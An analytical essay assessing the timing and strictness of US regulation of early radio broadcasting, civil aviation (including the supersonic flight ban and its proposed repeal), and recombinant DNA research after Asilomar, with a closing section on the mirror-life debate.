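The 1910 Act was too weak. It should fairly certainly have required a night radio watch, though it is much less certain that this omission cost lives on the Titanic. The 1912 amendment followed a disaster but was not otherwise late, since Congress had required radios less than two years earlier. Its requirements were probably about right, because a second operator was a modest expense for an ocean liner and the danger of missing a distress call was real.

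### Licences that the government could not refuse

Congress passed a separate Radio Act in August 1912 to reduce interference between transmitters on land and at sea. It gave distress calls priority, confined amateurs to short wavelengths that experts then thought nearly useless, and required every transmitter to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. It gave the Secretary no explicit power to refuse one. This caused little trouble while most stations sent telegraph messages, but regular broadcasting began in 1920, and by early 1923 the United States had more than 500 broadcasting stations.

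Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, tried to keep stations from interfering with each other by assigning them wavelengths and hours. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that he had to license the Intercity Radio Company even if its telegraph station would interfere with others, but that he could choose the wavelength that would interfere least. Zenith, a radio manufacturer, then challenged his power to assign wavelengths. Its Chicago station was allowed to broadcast only two hours a week, so it moved to a wavelength reserved for Canada. In April 1926 a federal court ruled that Hoover could not enforce restrictions that Congress had not written into the Act.

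In July the Justice Department advised Hoover that he had no authority to limit stations' wavelengths, hours or power, and he stopped trying. Congress had given his Commerce Department wide powers over civil aviation two months earlier but had not yet agreed on a new radio law. By February 1927 about 200 new stations had gone on the air, and many existing ones had changed wavelength or increased their power. More than 700 stations now shared fewer than 100 channels. When two stations broadcast on nearly the same frequency, their signals combine in a receiver to produce a whistle. At night, radio waves in the broadcast band reflect off the upper atmosphere and can travel hundreds of miles, so a new station could spoil reception in several states.

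The Radio Act of February 1927 created the Federal Radio Commission, which could refuse a licence, set a station's frequency and power, and consider whether a station served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Congress at first gave the commission its main licensing powers for one year, in effect setting a review date, then extended them repeatedly and removed the time limit in December 1929. The commission closed some stations, moved others and largely ended the worst interference.

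### Whether the courts could have done it

In a 1959 article, the economist Ronald Coase argued that the confusion had come from a lack of property rights. People would also get in each other's way on land if nobody owned it, and the usual solution is to define who owns what and let owners sell. Coase thought the government could do the same for radio frequencies. He also thought their scarcity did not justify a commission, because almost everything people want is scarce.

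The economist Thomas Hazlett went further in 1990, arguing that courts had already begun to establish such rights. In November 1926 an Illinois court held that a Chicago station owned by the Tribune newspaper had acquired a right to its frequency by using it first, and ordered a rival that had moved too close to that frequency to stay farther away from it. On Hazlett's account, Hoover did not need to give up control in 1926, and the resulting disorder helped him win a new law. Established broadcasters also preferred licensing because it protected them from newcomers, and politicians gained influence over what stations could say.

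Later events support part of this criticism. The Radio Commission did not widen the broadcast band to make room for more stations. Its successor, the Federal Communications Commission, froze new television licences from 1948 to 1952 and restricted cable television in the 1960s. Since 1994 it has auctioned many frequencies to mobile phone companies, which shows that something close to Coase's proposal can work, at least for some uses.

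But the Tribune case was a preliminary ruling by one state trial court, three months before the new Act. A station that suffered interference at night might have had to sue a dozen others in different states, and might not have known which were responsible. Under Coase's approach, somebody would also still have had to define the rights first. David Moss and Michael Fein replied in 2003 that many members of Congress rejected private ownership of frequencies partly because they feared that a few companies would control political debate, a danger that clearer property rights would not have removed.

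The 1912 Radio Act was clearly too weak to regulate broadcasting. Two courts identified powers it lacked, and serious interference followed when Hoover stopped regulating. But Congress wrote the Act before broadcasting existed, so its larger mistake was waiting until 1927 to change it, even though Hoover had been asking for stronger powers since 1922.

The 1927 Act was therefore late, although the harm was poor reception and lost business, not deaths. It was about right as a quick way to reduce interference. Its long-lasting limits on entry were probably premature, because preventing interference did not require officials to judge each station's service to the public or to keep new services waiting for years. This last judgment is tentative, since nobody can know whether the courts would have settled the competing claims, or how long they would have taken.

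## Civil aviation, with rules the industry wanted and a ban on supersonic flight

Aircraft makers and airlines had wanted federal rules for years when Congress gave Herbert Hoover's Commerce Department powers over civil aviation in May 1926. Aviation has since become the usual example of safety regulation that helped a new technology. WTOP's *America 250* repeats the common explanation that people wouldn't buy tickets until they believed flying was safe, and that federal standards convinced them. This is partly true, but the government also paid for much of what made flying safer. In 1973 it also banned civil supersonic flight over the United States, a rule its own aviation agency now calls outdated.

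### Flying before national rules

After the First World War the US Army sold off its training planes cheaply. In most states anyone could buy one and sell rides in it, with no licence and no inspection. Accidents involving these travelling pilots killed about 85 people in 1923.

European governments had moved faster. The Paris Convention of October 1919, negotiated at the peace conference, gave each country sovereignty over its airspace. Aircraft that crossed borders had to carry a registration mark and a certificate of airworthiness, fly with a licensed crew and follow common traffic rules. These rules were precautionary, since the first daily service between London and Paris was less than two months old. According to the American Aviation Historical Society, the registration letters that aircraft still carry originated in this agreement. The United States signed the convention but never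 ratified it.

American insurers tried to fill the gap. They could not price the risk of flying because pilots exaggerated their experience and left out their accidents, and nobody could check. From July 1921, a group of insurers would cover a plane only if Underwriters' Laboratories, a product-testing company, had registered it. The company wrote a rule book, checked pilots' references and offered to certify planes as airworthy. According to UL's *Safety Takes Flight*, the country had an estimated 1,200 civil pilots in 1921, but the scheme had registered only 47 of them by 1925. It certified only 11 planes. Because the scheme was voluntary, it could not reach pilots who flew without insurance, and they were probably the most dangerous.

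The Post Office's Air Mail Service shows what stricter practice could achieve with the aircraft of the time. It required pilots to have 500 hours of flying experience and regular medical examinations, and mechanics checked each plane after every trip. In the early 1920s the service had about one death for every several hundred thousand miles flown. Itinerant fliers had about one for every 13,500 miles in 1924. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of these rules, because itinerant fliers performed stunts, and they also carried passengers, so more people could die in each crash. But both groups flew mostly wartime designs, so better technology cannot explain a gap of at least thirty to one.

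### What the industry asked for

In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Downs describes an airline industry that faced a sceptical public and had inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance and almost no airports or marked routes. The industry wanted federal certificates to reassure passengers and insurers, and to keep out competitors who cut costs on maintenance. It also wanted the government to light the routes. Hoover called aviation the only industry that favoured its own regulation, but Downs considers this not quite accurate. Manufacturers distrusted each other, and defenders of states' rights objected to federal control of flights within a single state. Several bills failed before President Coolidge asked the banker Dwight Morrow to lead an inquiry, whose report persuaded Congress.

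The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for promoting aviation as well as regulating it. The Secretary had to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine pilots and mechanics, and set traffic rules. He could demand the design calculations for a new aircraft and change its rating as information came in. Anyone who lost a certificate could get a public hearing within about three weeks. The Act also authorised the government to build and run lights and radio aids along the airways, but not airports, and required the Weather Bureau to supply forecasts. Federal licensing covered only interstate and foreign commerce, but everyone who used the airways had to obey the traffic rules.

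The first detailed regulations took effect on 31 December 1926. According to General Aviation News (2011), they required a line inspection every 24 hours and a more thorough one every 100 hours. The National Aeronautic Association later awarded the Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch the Collier Trophy, one of aviation's main prizes. The award is less convincing as evidence of the industry's gratitude because William MacCracken, the lawyer who ran the branch, had helped to found the association and had drafted much of the Act.

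Domestic airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and nearly 400,000 in 1930. Certification may have contributed to this growth, but so did Charles Lindbergh's flight to Paris in 1927 and the airmail contracts that Congress authorised in 1925. The government had also lit about 18,000 miles of airways by 1933. Aviation is therefore good evidence that safety rules and public investment together can help an industry grow, but much weaker evidence about the effect of rules without investment.

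### How much safer flying became

The following figures are approximate and cover passengers on scheduled domestic airlines in the United States. No comparable series exists for the years before the Act.

| Year | Passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles |
|---|---|
| 1930 | 28 |
| 1935 | 5 |
| 1940 | 3 |
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1950 | 1 |
| 1955 | 0.8 |

The rate varied a lot from year to year because there were few crashes; it was about 10 in 1936 and 0.1 in 1954. Deaths per mile also exaggerate the improvement. Many crashes happen during take-off or landing, so a longer flight covers more miles at much the same risk. The average trip grew from a little over 200 miles in 1930 to about 500 in 1955. The risk of dying on one trip therefore fell from roughly 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 250,000, a fifteenfold improvement, compared with thirty-fivefold per mile.

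Certificates and licences alone cannot explain most of this fall, because airlines had needed them since 1927. Private pilots also needed federal licences, but private flying remained far more dangerous than airline travel. The equipment changed most after 1930. The Boeing 247 of 1933 and the Douglas airliners that followed were all-metal and could keep flying on one of their two engines. Pilots learned to fly by instruments, and radio beams guided them through cloud.

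However, regulation also influenced the equipment. In March 1931 a Fokker airliner lost a wing over Kansas, killing eight people, including the football coach Knute Rockne. Investigators suspected that the glue inside the wooden wing had deteriorated out of sight. The Aeronautics Branch temporarily barred planes of that type from carrying passengers and required inspections that made wooden wings expensive to keep. In 1932 the airline that had lost the plane, Transcontinental & Western Air, asked manufacturers for an all-metal aircraft that could take off with one engine stopped. Douglas responded with a design that led to the DC-3. It is impossible to say how much of this the regulator caused, because the airline also needed to repair its reputation after the crash.

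The American licensing rules were probably about as strict as they should have been, but they came late, seven years after the Paris Convention. The Air Mail Service had already shown that many of the deaths in those seven years were avoidable.

### Learning from crashes

The 1926 Act required the Secretary of Commerce to investigate accidents and make their causes public. The first steamboat law had instead relied on prosecuting negligent crews. If investigators can identify a defect, the regulator can make every operator fix it, so investigating one crash can make many other flights safer.

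Two fires in 1947 illustrate the process. In October a Douglas DC-6 burned in the air and crashed near Bryce Canyon in Utah, killing all 52 people on board. Less than three weeks later another DC-6 caught fire over New Mexico but landed safely, which gave investigators an intact aircraft to examine. They found that fuel could overflow through a vent when a crew moved it between tanks, and then enter the cabin heater's air intake. The airlines withdrew every DC-6 while Douglas modified the design, and the planes returned to service about four months later.

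This system took more than a decade to work properly. At first the Aeronautics Branch published only general statistics, because it feared that findings on particular crashes would be used in lawsuits. After public anger over Rockne's death, it began to release more. In 1934 Congress let the Commerce Department compel witnesses to testify, required it to publish its findings on fatal accidents, and barred lawyers from using its reports in damages claims.

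Downs notes that the department also had a conflict of interest, since its own radio aids or traffic rules might have contributed to a crash it was investigating. This became a scandal in 1935, when a crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department blamed the airline, and a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids. Congress responded with the *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938*, which created a separate Air Safety Board to investigate accidents.

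### Two airliners over the Grand Canyon

Investigation works less well for a danger that builds up gradually and takes expensive equipment to control. In the late 1940s airline traffic was outgrowing the system that kept planes apart. Senator Brewster reported in *A National Air Policy is Essential* (c. 1947) that airlines had carried 13.3 million passengers the previous year with equipment for perhaps two-thirds of that number. Congressional inquiries had already exposed shortcomings in air traffic control. The government bought some radar, but much too little to cover the country.

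On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United Airlines DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart. The TWA captain asked to climb to 21,000 feet, United's altitude. A controller refused because of the United plane, but then let him fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, which put him at 21,000 feet. Both planes then left the controlled airways, as pilots often did to save time or show passengers the view. Outside the airways, pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. A controller knew that both planes expected to cross the same line at the same altitude and at the same minute, but had no duty to warn them. The planes collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board.

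Investigators concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time, but could not establish why. Neither plane carried a flight recorder. In 1957 regulators ordered airlines to fit recorders to large aircraft, and Congress paid for more radar and controllers. But military flights still operated largely outside civilian control. In April and May 1958 two more airliners collided with military jets, killing 61 people. A bill to create a single agency reached the Senate the day after the second collision, and the Federal Aviation Act became law in August. It gave the new Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), control of airspace for civil and military aircraft. Its first head was sworn in on 1 November, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*.

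The "see and avoid" rule was too weak for fast airliners, and its replacement came late, about a decade after Congress had heard that the system was overloaded. Even after the 1958 Act, two airliners under air traffic control collided over New York in December 1960, killing 134 people.

### Why the 1973 ban limited speed

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. The boom follows the plane for the whole supersonic part of the flight, along a strip that can be 50 miles wide, so one flight across the country could disturb millions of people.

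For six months in 1964, the government tested how people would react to sonic booms by flying military jets over Oklahoma City. The jets made 1,253 booms, up to eight a day, with a planned pressure of about 1 to 2 pounds per square foot. By the end, 27 per cent of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. Thousands claimed damage, mostly to glass and plaster, though the government accepted few of the claims. The test may have understated the annoyance, because it included no booms at night.

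The FAA proposed a ban on supersonic flight in April 1970 and adopted it in March 1973, giving its reasons in the Federal Register. Several companies had asked it to limit the sonic boom instead of the speed. The FAA replied that nobody had supplied evidence for an acceptable boom level or shown that pressure was the right measure of annoyance. Depending on the weather, the same flight could produce an inaudible boom or a loud one. Pilots had an instrument that showed their speed, but none that showed how loud the boom was on the ground. The FAA therefore set the limit at Mach 1, the speed of sound, because crews could obey it and inspectors could enforce it.

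The FAA conceded that "no emergency now exists", since no civil supersonic airliner was yet in service. It acted early so that manufacturers would not invest in loud aircraft on the assumption that the government would eventually have to allow them. It promised to relax any restriction that proved unnecessary, but set no review date. It placed the burden of proof on the developer, but allowed supersonic tests in designated areas. A company could also fly outside those areas if it proved that no measurable boom would reach the ground. The FAA's *Special Flight Authorizations for Supersonic Aircraft* (2019) reports that one provision of the authorisation procedure had never been used, probably this one.

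### The proposed repeal

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with a temporary noise standard. The agency had not published a proposal when the deadline passed in December 2025. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), published in July, proposes to let civil aircraft exceed Mach 1 if the pressure of the boom at the surface stays at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a ninth of the pressure of the mildest booms planned for Oklahoma City. Comments closed on 17 August, and the rule was still pending when DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reviewed it later that month. No final rule seems to have followed by early December 2026.

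The proposal relies mainly on a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air where airliners cruise, so a descending shock wave bends upwards. If the plane is only slightly supersonic, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground, leaving at most a low rumble. NASA measured the effect in flight tests, and Boom Supersonic demonstrated it in February 2025. To work out how fast a plane can fly along its route without a boom reaching the ground, an operator needs accurate weather data and a computer model, neither of which was good enough in 1973.

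In standard conditions the limit is about Mach 1.15, roughly a third faster than an ordinary airliner. A plane like Concorde, which cruised at Mach 2, would still be too loud. The FAA also has no noise standard yet for new supersonic aircraft at take-off and landing, and it does not expect anyone to apply for approval of a new design because of this rule alone. The President's order requires final noise standards by June 2027, this time with a process for periodic review. *CEI comments on enabling supersonic flight* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, supports the repeal but calls for the final rule to go further.

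### Whether the ban or the cost held the aircraft back

The ban was probably not all that kept large supersonic airliners from flying over the United States, although Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* describes it as the one regulation blocking the return of supersonic travel there. Congress stopped paying for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, before the ban took effect. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, and Pan Am complained of its short range, small payload and high running costs. Oil prices then rose sharply, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a wide-bodied jet. Only the British and French state airlines ever bought it.

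British Airways and Air France could fly Concorde supersonically across the Atlantic, which the American ban did not cover. Yet nobody built a successor for that route, even after Concorde retired in 2003. The Soviet Union had no such ban and flew its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, overland between Moscow and Alma-Ata from 1977, but it stopped carrying passengers after 55 flights. The Tu-144 was unreliable and expensive, so its failure does not prove that a better aircraft would have failed too.

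These examples also leave out the aircraft that the ban may have prevented. Domestic American routes were a large part of the possible market, and selling more planes would have spread the cost of development. One company warned the FAA in 1973 that nobody would finance a small supersonic plane if its makers had to build it before learning whether they could use it. The FAA answered that investors should bear that risk, not the public. The designated test areas resemble the small trials that economists recommend, but they could not solve this problem, because a successful test did not guarantee permission to sell flights. Aerion, an American company, planned a business jet that would use Mach cutoff over land. It closed in 2021 for lack of money, despite reporting orders worth more than $11 billion. The ban may have made investors more reluctant, but the jet also needed a new engine and several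 billion dollars.

There are probably no supersonic airliners mostly because of the economics of the aircraft, but the ban may have delayed smaller and quieter ones by years. The ban's cost is hard to estimate. The FAA estimates only the paperwork savings from repeal, about $2.4 million, and leaves out the loss from aircraft that were never developed.

The ban was about right for loud booms, because they did annoy people and even the proposed repeal would keep them illegal. Once engineers could reliably predict which flights would make no boom on the ground, perhaps in the 2010s, the ban became too strict for those flights. The FAA promised in 1973 to review the ban as knowledge improved, but it did not propose lifting it until a president ordered it to 52 years later.

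## Recombinant DNA, with a research pause and guidelines later relaxed

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after two and a half years, far sooner than the Federal Aviation Administration moved to lift its supersonic ban. Biologists had asked for the rules before the technique had harmed anyone, and some of them soon tried to get rid of the rules.

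Biologists make recombinant DNA with enzymes that cut DNA at a particular sequence and leave ends that stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. In California in 1973, John Morrow, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues used one of these enzymes to splice a frog gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. They put the plasmid into bacteria, which copied the frog gene as they multiplied. If bacteria could also make proteins from animal genes, they could manufacture human hormones.

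### Why biologists stopped

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to join bacterial DNA to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz hoped to copy the virus's genes in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and exchanges DNA with other bacteria. After Mertz described the plan at a summer course, the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg thought the danger small but postponed the experiment.

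Some evidence about the virus was already reassuring. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) reports that available information on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. But nobody had studied the virus's genes inside a gut bacterium. After Boyer described the new splicing method at a conference in June 1973, participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some scientists requesting plasmids planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

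In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, known as the Berg letter. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and linking the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting, while conceding that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

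The pause had no legal force. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted seven months and did not restrict most other work with recombinant DNA.

### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the guests, who were nearly all molecular biologists. The plasmid specialists presented a long list of restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked which of them had experience handling organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted they had too little.

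Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The meeting moved too fast for people to absorb this kind of argument. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that government agencies might take over. Fredrickson thinks the warning made them more determined to agree on something by noon the next day.

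They did agree, with four or five votes against, including those of Cohen and of James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that most experiments resume, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. These included physical barriers and the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They recommended delaying a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes or genes from highly dangerous microbes. They also recommended that standards be stricter at first and change as knowledge improved.

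### The guidelines of 1976

The day after the conference, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the agreement as interim rules. The committee then spent most of a year writing detailed guidelines, which NIH issued in June 1976. They divided laboratories into four levels, P1 to P4, much like the four proposed at Asilomar.

| Level | Main precautions | Source of DNA typically assigned to it in 1976 |
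|---|---|---|
| P1 | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| P2 | As P1, with restricted access and no pipetting by mouth | Insects |
| P3 | As P2, with gloves and air pressure kept below that outside | Rats and other mammals |
| P4 | Airlocks, changes of clothing, showers, treatment of air and waste | Tumour viruses and most human DNA |

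The level also depended on how thoroughly scientists had weakened the bacteria. Very few P4 laboratories existed, so a P4 rating often amounted to a ban.

The guidelines were a condition of federal research funding. They did not bind private companies, and scientists who paid for their own work could in principle ignore them. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, issued them before finishing the environmental study that the law seemed to require. He explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that scientists were becoming less willing to follow the Asilomar agreement and that several towns were threatening their own rules or bans.

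### Cambridge and Congress

The best-known local dispute was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory and some of its biologists opposed it. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned about them from a newspaper article. He had long enjoyed fighting the university and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci also had a serious point, because people in industrial East Cambridge lived close to their workplaces and nobody had asked them about the risks.

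In the summer of 1976 the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor, to study the hazards. The board reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead with some safeguards beyond NIH's. The city then banned P4 work and made the NIH guidelines legally binding on all other recombinant DNA research. Until Harvard's new laboratory was ready, its biologists had to borrow space at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or farther away.

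In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. NIH and other agencies had concluded that only a new law could extend the guidelines to private laboratories, and they outlined a fairly modest one, which Senator Edward Kennedy revised radically. Scientists who had ignored the issue began to lobby when they read the proposed penalties. Congress lost interest, and none of the bills became law.

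### How NIH relaxed its own rules

By the end of 1976 it was clear that the guidelines needed changing. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote them had not brought in infectious disease specialists, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to start an epidemic. Three expert meetings supplied some of this missing expertise.

Specialists in infection met at Bethesda, Maryland, in August 1976 and began to set out what a microbe needs to spread. In June 1977 a larger meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the evidence on K-12. After decades in laboratories, the strain colonised the human gut poorly, and a single added gene would not supply the many traits needed to cause an epidemic. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported unanimous agreement that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Virologists who met at Ascot, England, in January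 1978 concluded that a virus's genes inside K-12 were generally no more dangerous than the virus itself, and usually less so.

The Falmouth agreement was narrower than it seemed. Some participants wrote to NIH that they had not settled whether K-12 could pass its plasmids to hardier strains, or what might happen to an individual laboratory worker. *Molecular Politics*, a history by Susan Wright, describes the meetings as a political as well as a scientific process that narrowed a broad question about hazards to one about epidemics, which was easier to answer reassuringly. The criticism is fair given what scientists knew in 1977, but later experience has supported the Falmouth conclusion much more than its critics' concerns.

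NIH also paid for a direct test of whether the guidelines were needed. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin studied whether bacteria carrying the genes of a mouse tumour virus could infect mice. The guidelines delayed the experiment by requiring a P4 laboratory, and opponents sued to stop it, but a court ruled for the government in March 1978. The results, published in 1979, showed that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, though critics noted that some preparations of the copied DNA did infect animals.

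NIH could relax the guidelines without Congress because its director could set conditions for the research it funded. But the 1976 guidelines included no procedure for revision. The advisory committee began a new version in January 1977 and presented it in September. The review that followed lasted until December 1978 and included a public hearing, more expert meetings, an environmental assessment, a second hearing and negotiations with Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare. Califano approved the new version on the condition that the committee add more members from outside science.

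The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered the required containment level for others, and let the NIH director make further changes after public notice and advice from the agency's advisory committee. NIH then amended them about every three months. In 1980 it moved most work with the K-12 strain of *E. coli* to the lowest containment level, and by about 1982 local committees at universities handled most of the remaining oversight.

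### What the delay cost

The original guidelines barely changed for thirty months. In the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the advisory committee, estimates that Asilomar and the committee together set research back by two or three years at most. That seems high as an average, because only 53 months passed between the Berg letter and the first relaxation, and during most of them scientists could do a great deal of work at P1 and P2. The estimate is more plausible for research on tumour viruses, which needed P4. If so, much of the delay fell on cancer research, even though the precaution was meant to protect people from cancer.

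Diabetics then used insulin from pigs and cattle, and three groups were racing to get bacteria to produce human insulin. At the University of California, San Francisco, Axel Ullrich copied the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that the group kept working with the material after discovering the breach in February but eventually destroyed the successful copies. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

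The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for work with human DNA, so in 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its experiment to Porton Down, a British centre for research on biological warfare. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples, a problem unrelated to the guidelines.

Boyer had meanwhile co-founded Genentech, which avoided the problem by building the insulin gene from chemicals. The strictest rules applied to DNA taken from animals and people because it might include hidden viruses, which a synthetic gene did not contain. The chemist Arthur Riggs, who worked on the project, later said that the controversy had influenced this choice. Genentech announced bacterial human insulin in September 1978, before NIH had relaxed its guidelines, and American patients could buy it from late 1982. The guidelines therefore had more effect on who made human insulin first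 than on when it was made. Since animal insulin was available throughout, a delay of a few months would probably have caused few deaths.

Participants disagreed about whether the alarm had been worth it. Watson called for an end to the pause at Asilomar itself, and in 1978 published an article, "Trying to Bury Asilomar". Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organisers, complained in 1979 that the advisory committee was coming to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. Around 1980 some organisers proposed abolishing the committee they had helped to create. Asked in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, Berg answered, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do", but said he did not know whether he would do it again, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

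Berg was later more positive. In *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), he and Singer describe the conference as the start of an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy.

### Whether the guidelines bought trust

The usual defence of the guidelines is that they won public confidence and prevented harsher restrictions. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg as saying that scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The fear was reasonable, given twelve bills in Congress and a moratorium in Cambridge. The guidelines let NIH tell Congress that it already had rules and was revising them as evidence came in.

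But the scientists' own warning had created much of the pressure. In 1981 the Genetics Institute, a company founded by a Harvard biologist, assured people in Somerville, next to Cambridge, that its work was safe. An alderman asked how residents should feel about something that had frightened scientists five years before. The company gave up on the site. The public might well have reacted worse if biologists had kept quiet and a newspaper had then discovered the tumour-virus experiments, but nobody can know. The defence is therefore plausible, though it rests on little more than the order of events.

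The Cambridge ordinance made the city more predictable for companies, a benefit its opponents did not expect. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its finance director preferred Cambridge despite the stricter rules, because the dispute there was settled and it was unclear what the surrounding towns would do. The company helped the city rewrite the ordinance to cover manufacturing. Scheffler counts ninety Boston-area communities with such rules by 2024, when the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. The nearby universities explain most of that cluster, but the local rules evidently did not prevent it.

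### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, the MIT virologist who opened the conference, excluded weapons and the genetic engineering of people from discussion. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who would control the research, but did not invite him.

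This allowed the conference to reach agreement in four days, but it also meant skipping much of what worried other people, including fears that laboratory safety levels could not address. For example, *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, quotes a 1975 New York Times report that connected recombinant DNA with "armies of obedient slaves".

The omission of weapons looks more serious now. The Soviet Union, which sent delegates to Asilomar, was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, took effect a month after the conference but had no inspection system. Better discussion at Asilomar would hardly have stopped a secret state programme, but deliberate misuse was a real danger and the guidelines did almost nothing about it.

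The Asilomar conference also left out commerce. Few participants knew that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, four months after both men signed the call for a pause.

Several historians returned to these gaps for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Yi finds little evidence that the rules controlled the commercial race that followed, and concludes that by the late 1970s arguments about patents and competition were overshadowing those about safety. Scheffler thinks historians have paid too much attention to national policy and too little to the towns, where the questions raised at Asilomar stayed open for decades. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) correct the American emphasis by showing that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped to shape guidelines on both sides of the ocean. In an editorial, *Two golden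 anniversaries in the biological sciences*, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) contrast the conference, organised by individual scientists, with the weapons treaty, organised by governments. The reassessment is mostly about who made the decisions and what they chose not to discuss, and none of this work revives the original fear of an accidental epidemic.

### Separate verdicts on the pause and the guidelines

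The pause was about right for experiments that would make bacteria produce toxins or resist useful antibiotics. Such bacteria are dangerous whatever method produces them, and NIH still requires special approval for the riskiest of these experiments. The pause was premature for animal-virus DNA, because the danger proved small. It was still a reasonable decision in 1974, because nobody had yet tested the danger and the pause lasted only seven months.

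The 1976 guidelines were premature for most of the experiments they covered, which involved ordinary genes in a weakened laboratory strain. The best evidence comes from the years after 1979, when thousands of laboratories did the same work with few special precautions. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that three decades of research had not accidentally produced any new epidemic pathogen. The guidelines' limits on toxin genes and highly dangerous microbes were about right.

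Some of the excess was avoidable at the time. Anderson's evidence was available in February 1975, and a meeting like Falmouth could have taken place before NIH issued the guidelines instead of a year later. Because the guidelines had no revision procedure, the mistake stayed in place for eighteen months after Falmouth.

### The argument over mirror life

Biologists have recently faced a similar choice about mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made such an organism. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria unless strong evidence shows they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. Some of them had previously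 hoped to build mirror cells. In 2025 a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a moratorium.

In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar for an anniversary meeting, the Spirit of Asilomar, with mirror life on the agenda. Both sides of the mirror-life debate can cite the recombinant DNA pause, which showed that biologists can agree to stop research but also that they can overestimate a danger. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in Nature in 2025 against halting that work, because a mirror organism is still a distant prospect and the molecules could be useful as drugs. The 38 scientists also want most research on individual molecules to remain unrestricted.

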